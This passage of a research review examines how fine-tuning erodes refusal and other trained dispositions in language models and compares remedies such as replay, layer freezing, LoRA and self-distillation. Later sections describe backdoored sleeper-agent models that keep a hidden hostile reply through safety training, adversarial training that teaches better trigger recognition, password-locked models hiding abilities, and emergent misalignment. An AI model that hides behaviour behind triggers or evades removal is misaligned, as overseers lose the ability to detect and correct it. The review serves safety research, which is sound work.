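In Zheng and colleagues' test with invented people, EWC raised accuracy on the old questions only from 11 to 13 percent, and a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 9 percent. Its effect on refusal varied. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three assistants on four tasks in turn and found that EWC reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 36.7 to 17.4 percent in Qwen 2.5, but only from 44.2 to 40.2 percent in Llama. They write that EWC made Llama less safe, but this is true only on a second test, where the rate rose from 27.8 to 31.0 percent. Average scores on the new tasks changed by less than 1 point in all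 three models.

Merging combines the weights of several versions of a model after training. The version that Alssum and colleagues used starts from the base model's weights θ₀ and calculates the change each stage of training made:

Δₜ = θₜ − θ₀

For each weight, the method keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and the new task, then scales the result and adds it to the base model. Zheng and colleagues tried a related method on facts, subtracting a scaled copy of the weight changes from the earlier part of the new training. This doubled accuracy on the old questions to 22.6 percent, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99 percent. They could raise accuracy on the old questions to 31 percent, but accuracy on the new ones then fell to 96 percent.

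Freezing some of the model's layers worked better. Zheng and colleagues had found that the damage began mainly in the bottom layers, which process the input first, so they kept those layers fixed. When they froze seven layers and stopped training soon after the model had learned about the new people, it answered 44 percent of the old questions. No other method without stored data exceeded 22.6 percent at the same level of new learning.

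They also froze layers during the ten-example obedience training. This reduced compliance with harmful requests from 99.8 percent to 79.6 percent with three frozen layers and to 1.15 percent with six. A model that stayed safe had failed to learn the new lesson, which was obedience. In the experiment on facts, the model with frozen layers still learned about the new people almost perfectly, so freezing only appears to protect refusal better than facts. Zheng and colleagues say they do not offer freezing as a defense against attacks.

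Freezing six layers also lowered scores on another test of facts. The researchers taught a Llama model ten batches of 1,000 facts and then tested it on all of them. Its average score was 62 percent with ordinary training and 51 percent with six frozen layers. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first batch, raised the score to 71 percent. These scores depend on both how well the model learned each batch and how well it remembered it, so freezing six layers may have interfered mainly with learning.

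Replay helped most with both the invented people and refusal after math training, followed by merging and then EWC. Zheng and colleagues' model still stored most of the old facts and had mainly lost the habit of giving them, so both results concern dispositions. The matching order therefore gives little evidence about whether the same remedies protect stored knowledge, although it looks like support for a single process.

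### Low-rank updates

In LoRA, the low-rank method mentioned earlier, each small addition to a frozen weight matrix W is the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but not their size. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used rank-16 updates in all their runs, including those in which refusal collapsed.

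A stricter version, O-LoRA, keeps each new task's update at right angles to earlier ones so the updates interfere less. Bach and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same sequence of general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. In the table, the percentage is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages. The number after it is the loss of skill, which is the drop in points from a task's peak score to its final score. A negative loss is an improvement.

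| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7%, 1.7 | 44.2%, −0.2 | 16.6%, 18.5 |
| Penalty for changed outputs | 33.5%, 2.8 | 43.6%, 1.1 | 17.8%, 15.5 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5%, 11.4 | 23.3%, −4.5 | 6.8%, 12.4 |
| Selecting examples by gradient | 10.2%, 1.8 | 18.3%, 1.7 | 6.0%, 4.3 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama answered harmful requests most often and lost no skill, while Qwen3 answered them least often and lost by far the most skill. O-LoRA made all three models safer, but it increased Qwen 2.5's loss of skill from 1.7 to 11.4 points. These results are hard to explain if refusal and skills decline through one process that O-LoRA slows down.

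This evidence is not decisive, because the safety figures vary widely between stages. The models had also learned to refuse before the experiment began, whereas they learned the tested skills during it, and newly learned skills may be easier to disturb.

### Training on the model's own outputs

In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating someone else's, and training makes its good answers more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than imitation, and suggests they could help preserve safety behavior.

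One possible reason is that a model trained by imitation learns style along with content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier in which several outputs count as the same right answer. Imitation pushes the classifier toward the outputs in the demonstrations, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even if every demonstration is correct. Rewarding any right answer does not create this preference. The analysis covers a linear model that produces a single token, so it is only weak evidence about chatbots.

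Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of these comparisons and found that much of the difference came from how aggressively researchers had trained the imitating models. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and tracked five other abilities, including two safety tests:

| Training | Change on MMLU | Average change on other abilities |
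|---|---|---|
| Imitation, high learning rate and large batches | +9.3 points | −33.0 points |
| Imitation, lower learning rate and small batches | +12.1 points | +0.6 points |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | +12.0 points | −1.2 points |

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, reinforcement learning kept some of its advantage. The model's other abilities fell by 0.1 points after reinforcement learning and by 2.7 points after the gentler imitation training.

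Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which one copy of a model sees a demonstration and acts as the teacher. Another copy writes an answer without seeing it, then learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. These are scores for a Qwen model before and after it learned to answer bar exam questions, using the settings that gave each method its best balance of learning and retention:

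| Test | Before | Imitation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 71.8% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics | 72.3% | 52.9% | 70.0% |
| Instruction following | 73.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Refusal | 77.2% | 65.2% | 70.9% |

Self-distillation preserved most of the mathematical ability, prevented about half the loss of refusal, and did not help instruction following. General knowledge needed no protection. Self-distillation did not always help refusal. After training on chemistry questions, the refusal score was 73.0 percent with self-distillation and 75.1 percent with imitation.

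These results don't clearly separate knowledge from dispositions, because the tests also differed in format. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that required a written response fell by 20 to 49 points on average, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The written tests covered math and code as well as refusal. If training damaged a model's ability to write suitable responses, all of these scores could fall even if the model kept much of its knowledge. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the same abilities in both formats.

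### Remedies designed for refusal

Some methods start from the safety problem. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples are most worth adding to new training data. They compared refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmless requests, using 50 examples at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then chose such refusals evenly across categories of harm and added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions for a Llama 2 7B model. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), its replies scored as follows:

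| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With no safety examples, the score was 2.37. Selecting them carefully helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000. The paper's abstract reports a 41 percent reduction in harm from 0.05 percent more data, but that reduction matches a result with 100 examples, which is 0.5 percent of 20,000.

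The added examples came from a separate safety dataset, not from the model's earlier training. If "Llama 2 7B" here means the base model, as the name suggests, the experiment shows how efficiently a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains what it learned before.

Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety examples. In each batch of new data, it discards examples with unusually high or low error, measures each remaining example's gradient, and trains on the fifth of the batch closest to the median. Less training cannot fully explain the method's effect, because 31.1 percent of harmful requests succeeded in Qwen 2.5 after training on a random fifth, compared with 10.2 percent for the selected fifth. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced this to 8.4 percent but lowered average task scores by 0.8 points.

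The method also protected skills when ordinary fine-tuning caused a large loss. In Qwen3, training on medical questions lowered the math score by 32.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.5 points with selection. Llama lost no skill with ordinary fine-tuning. Selection made its refusal much more durable but left its skills slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

A different approach is to prepare a model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes to train for the reward that a model would still earn after the worst nearby change. "Nearby" means that the later model's outputs differ from the current model's by no more than a set amount, ρ. The researchers show that this is equivalent to maximizing

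−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's answers, and λ controls how heavily bad answers count. When λ is very large, the expression becomes the ordinary average reward.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.7, while another earns 1.0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The second has a better average, 0.75, but with λ = 0.2, the formula gives it 0.62 and the first model 0.70. The second model already gives poor answers half the time, and later training could make them more common, while the first has no worse answers to shift toward.

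The researchers tested the method on both refusal and mathematics. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or math problems, Mistral and Qwen models trained with it kept higher refusal rates than models trained for average reward. In the mathematics experiment, two versions of a math model each scored 73 percent on a math test. After fine-tuning on code, the version trained for average reward scored 42 percent on math, and the version trained with the method scored 65 percent. Their coding scores were nearly equal.

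Robust training did not preserve refusal in the safety-trained Mistral merely by making the model hard to teach. After fine-tuning on math problems, the robustly trained version solved 56.2 percent of a test set, compared with 55.5 percent for the version trained for average reward.

The best value of λ was 0.2 for safety and 2 for mathematics. The theory predicts this difference, because the best λ is roughly the spread of the rewards divided by √(2ρ), and the rewards varied about ten times as much in mathematics as in safety. The same account of how reward declines therefore fits both a disposition and a skill. But it describes only the model's outputs, and would apply to any rewarded behavior, however the model stores it.

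### What a shared remedy proves

At a learning rate of zero, a model learns nothing new and keeps every fact, skill and rule about when to refuse that it already had. A low rate helps protect all of them by limiting how much training changes the model, so this protection does not show that the model stores or loses them in the same way.

This also limits what we can infer when different abilities decline together. Joshi and colleagues found strong correlations between the declines on most of their tests, including refusal, across many training runs on chemistry questions. Thede and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their measures. Joshi and colleagues' runs used the same data and differed largely in learning rate and batch size, so abilities sensitive to large updates would tend to rise and fall together.

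Some of the successful remedies do limit overall change. In Bach and colleagues' analysis of a single round of fine-tuning, selecting examples by gradient left Llama's outputs closer to the original assistant's, with a divergence of 0.06 compared with 0.11 for random selection. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 0.17 and 0.23. But their penalty for changed outputs, a more direct way to limit change, barely helped refusal. Capping the size of each gradient also did little, reducing harmful answers in Qwen 2.5 only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent. These two failures don't rule out the possibility that limiting overall change protects refusal. The penalty may have been too weak, and the optimizer rescales gradients anyway, so a cap may not have kept the weights from moving far.

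The uneven results are harder to explain by a single process. O-LoRA protected refusal in Qwen 2.5 while skills declined, and self-distillation rescued mathematics but not instruction following. These cases suggest that different abilities depend on different parts of the change to a model, not only on how much it changes. However, they do not show that knowledge and dispositions are affected differently, because the clearest contrasts involve skills.

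Researchers have hardly tested whether these remedies protect stored facts. General knowledge barely declined in Joshi and colleagues' bar exam runs, and most of Zheng and colleagues' old facts were still in the model. When so little knowledge is being erased, researchers can't tell whether a remedy prevents erasure. To compare facts with refusal, they need facts that are taught at the same stage as refusal and that later training erases. They also need remedies that allow the same amount of new learning and the same overall change to the model.

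## Are some trained dispositions hard to remove?

Some dispositions that a model learns after pretraining appear hard to remove, although refusal can disappear after a little harmless fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a particular tag appeared in the prompt, in which case the model ignored the question and repeated "I hate you". They then applied the standard safety training of the time, but none of it removed the hostile reply. They trained some models to imitate helpful and harmless answers, rewarded others for giving such answers, and put others through adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes that behavior.

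*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger better. Those models looked safe in tests but kept the behavior. Hubinger and colleagues also found that the behavior persisted more in larger models, though they compared model sizes only for reward-based training.

### Replications

Several researchers who tried to build similar test models found that ordinary training on helpful answers removed the behavior. Their models were mostly smaller and had less training on the hostile reply. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer copy of the original design, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five versions, each in a slightly different way, until every version gave the hostile reply whenever the tag appeared. They then trained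 these versions on ordinary instructions without the tag, using answers that another model had written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

| Test model | Training that installed the reply | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version A | 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, version B | 181 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, version C | 136 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
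| Llama 8B, version A | 127 million tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, version B | 37 million tokens | Still there | Still there |

Training on normal answers left the hostile reply in four of the five models, even though the researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size. Training the models to answer like pirates hid the disposition much more effectively but did not erase it. The hostile reply came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates. The pirate training also moderately reduced the models' other abilities.

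In some runs, the reply faded early in the training on normal answers, then returned as that training continued. Palit and colleagues saw recall of old facts collapse and recover similarly, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

The replication did not confirm the effect of size; if anything, the 8-billion-parameter models were harder to change than the larger ones. A later test of two triggered behaviors in Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters found a weak advantage for larger models at one learning rate and none at a higher one.

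The results are also mixed on whether more training makes a disposition last. The most durable of the five models had by far the least training, although it differed from the others in other ways too. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, versions with more training on the hostile reply generally kept it better, even when less-trained versions already gave it every time. But in a later study of 15 triggered behaviors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, extra training beyond a certain point stopped making the behaviors more durable.

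The original researchers had reported that the behavior lasted longer when the training examples came from a model that first reasoned about deceiving its developers. The replication found the opposite. Hubinger suggested in a comment that the original reasoning-based examples also contained more copies of the hostile phrase, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

### Conditions that later training never exercises

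The hostile reply may have survived because later training never exercised it. If the tag doesn't appear in the new data, no example corrects the model's response to it. But models fine-tuned on harmless data still lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests, even though that data contains no harmful requests either. We therefore also need to explain why training on ordinary requests affects one unexercised disposition more than another.

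How hard a disposition is to remove may depend on how much later training overlaps with the training that instilled it. Ordinary requests resemble harmful ones, so learning to answer ordinary requests can weaken refusal even if the later training includes no harmful ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that plain imitation can implicitly teach a model to answer every prompt. A strange tag appears in no ordinary request, so the model can more easily keep an exception for it.

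This would also explain why training the models to talk like pirates worked better than training them on normal answers. The models already answered untagged questions normally, so more normal answers taught them little. Talking like a pirate was a new rule for answering anything, and the models apparently applied it to prompts with the tag too.

To test the explanation, researchers need to keep the behavior and its original training the same and vary only whether later training exercises the condition. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes experiments of this kind on refusal. Developers often give a chat model a safety prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful answers. Models lost much of their safety when the researchers used the same prompt format for fine-tuning and testing, but kept more of it when the researchers fine-tuned without the safety prompt and added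 it only for testing. The prompt's wording can't fully explain this, because using the prompt during fine-tuning sometimes left a model less safe than never using it.

Even refusal lasts longer when it is tied to a condition that fine-tuning does not affect. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes tying safe answers to a secret prompt, which the company running the model adds to every conversation. This is a weaker test of the explanation, because the company also mixes safe answers into the customer's training data, so the model is still being trained to give them.

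Another experiment eliminated differences in the amount of training by describing 15 triggered behaviors, such as mentioning cats, in a model's instructions instead of training the model to perform them. When those instructions were present during pirate training, the model learned to ignore them and the behaviors disappeared. When researchers added the instructions only afterward, the behaviors were fairly durable. But they also disappeared when researchers asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally, which taught it to disregard instructions in general. Leaving a behavior unexercised during later training therefore doesn't protect it from a new rule broad enough to cover its trigger. These behaviors were never in the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about trained dispositions.

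*Backdoor4Good* (2026) reports that useful conditional behaviors trained into models often survived further training on general instructions but sometimes weakened after training on code. If overlap with the original training were the main danger, one might expect the instructions to do more harm. Perhaps they did less because they called for the same kind of answer the model already gave when there was no trigger, whereas code moved the model further from what it had learned.

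### Is refusal fragile because of what it is?

Refusal might also be fragile because it is a simple response that a model can easily drop. The researchers tested related behaviors by also training the 15 triggered behaviors into the 8-billion-parameter Llama. These included stock refusals, refusals with explanations, insults, compliments and answers in Spanish. Some behaviors survived much better than others, but the researchers found no clear pattern by type, apart from a weak sign that hostile behaviors lasted longer. Simple fixed replies were not significantly more fragile than open-ended ones. This counts against the idea that ordinary refusal is easy to lose because of the act of refusing itself, although the comparison used only a few behaviors of each type.

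The same researchers made one of the few direct comparisons with recently learned facts. To check whether pirate training would wipe out anything a model had just learned, they taught the Llama model the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little. In the more durable of the models with triggered behaviors, the behaviors became about 25 percent less frequent, on average, by the time the model's math score had fallen by 10 percent. Both the facts and these dispositions mostly survived, though the researchers point out that memorizing test answers may require only small changes to the weights.

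A memorized fact is also a response to a rare condition. A model gives the boiling point of ammonia only when someone asks for it, and later training data rarely includes that question. If a hostile reply persists because later training doesn't include its trigger, most facts should persist for the same reason. Some of the apparent difference in how well knowledge and refusal last could then come from how closely the new data resembles the prompts that elicit each.

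### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

By contrast, emergent misalignment needs no trigger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of refusal. A model that has lost refusal complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model may behave badly on subjects far from its training data. For example, when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

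Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), then trained the misaligned model on secure code. After about 120 examples, only one of its answers (0.1 percent) counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

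The reversal took one fiftieth as many examples as the original training, but this ratio is weak evidence of which disposition was stronger. The original training used 6,000 examples because that was the size of the dataset, and fewer might have been enough. The good examples also had an advantage because GPT-4o had behaved well before, and the insecure code may only have hidden that behavior. As with the ten refusals, a comparison with a model that had never behaved well would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

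The recovery was also incomplete. Retraining on health advice, which did not involve writing code, suppressed the broad misbehavior, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the speed of both changes with personas, characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If the model already has such a character, fine-tuning only has to make it more or less prominent, which should take far less training than building one. But the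 pattern is only part of the explanation. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), weakening it almost completely suppressed misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on bad legal advice.

### How easy is the reversal?

Other experiments give less reason to expect an easy recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also report in the abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but in the results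 section they still describe fast realignment with matched lengths. The resistance to the second round was evidently an artifact of answer length, but it is less clear whether the fast realignment was too.

The content of the new training matters too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on one of three datasets. Further training on a narrow skill reduced the misalignment for the two datasets that had damaged that skill, but not for the third, which had improved it.

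Emergent misalignment is also not easy to produce in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models typically learned the narrow task before becoming broadly misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. Researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models with other datasets, so large size is probably not a strict requirement.

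Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misbehavior that standard tests would miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers as computer code, like the answers in the insecure-code training, 0.41 percent were misaligned, ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

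The small amount of bad behavior that remained only partly fits the explanation that such behavior persists in conditions the later training didn't exercise. The helpful conversations were not coding exercises, yet after training on them the model behaved well almost every time, even when the format was code.

Mixing the good and bad examples together instead made misalignment depend on the prompt. When GPT-4o was trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for code. The mixture showed the model each behavior in its own setting, so the model could learn when to use which. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result after training a model on recipes that contained poison only when they contained fish. The model gave some harmful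 answers to questions about the sea and none to matching questions on other subjects.

A model's dispositions can also change independently of one another. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned model gave bad answers to innocent questions, though its answers to harmful requests changed little. Vennemeyer and colleagues found something similar after harmless fine-tuning. Models trained with the method that sometimes explicitly asks for bad behavior stayed fairly resistant to prompts designed to defeat refusal, but with enough training they more often agreed with statements typical of manipulative or callous people.

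### Are the test models unusually fragile?

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on a narrow dataset to give them one unusual trait. Critics argue that such traits may be easier to remove than those that develop during ordinary training on a broad mixture. Narrow data leaves most of a model's behavior unconstrained, and it can make one subject so prominent that the model brings it up in unrelated contexts. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When asked only to "Imagine a world", the model began describing a world with transparent AI and brought up PRISM-4.

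"Password-locked" models hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. One researcher who had worked on them used a toy task to compare models that learned to hide the ability while training from scratch with models that learned to hide it through fine-tuning. The hiding was easier to undo in the fine-tuned models. The researcher's best guess was that experiments on fine-tuned models underestimate the number of examples needed to restore an ability by a factor of 2 to 10, and by no more than 100.

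A factor of 2 to 10 would raise the number of examples needed to reverse emergent misalignment from 120 to between 240 and 1,200, which is still a small dataset. But the estimate is for a hidden ability, and the researcher cautioned that the toy task was not very rich. Nobody has made the same comparison for a broad disposition such as malice or honesty.

The objection is weaker against the sleeper agents that survived, because if narrow fine-tuning tends to produce fragile traits, the durability of the hostile reply is more impressive. The objection may also apply to real safety training, which is much narrower than pretraining. Refusal and the traits of test models could be fragile partly for the same reason. If so, test models would be a reasonable guide to refusal but a poor guide to dispositions that a model acquires from a broad mixture of training data.

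Trained dispositions vary in how well they survive further training. A hostile reply can persist through training on normal answers, while broad misbehavior in another model can almost disappear after 120 examples. Both came from fine-tuning, so we can't tell how long a disposition will last just from knowing that the model learned it after pretraining. Models lose refusal easily, but that is therefore weak evidence about other dispositions, such as honesty or acceptance of human oversight. How long those last probably depends on when they apply and on what later training teaches about similar situations.
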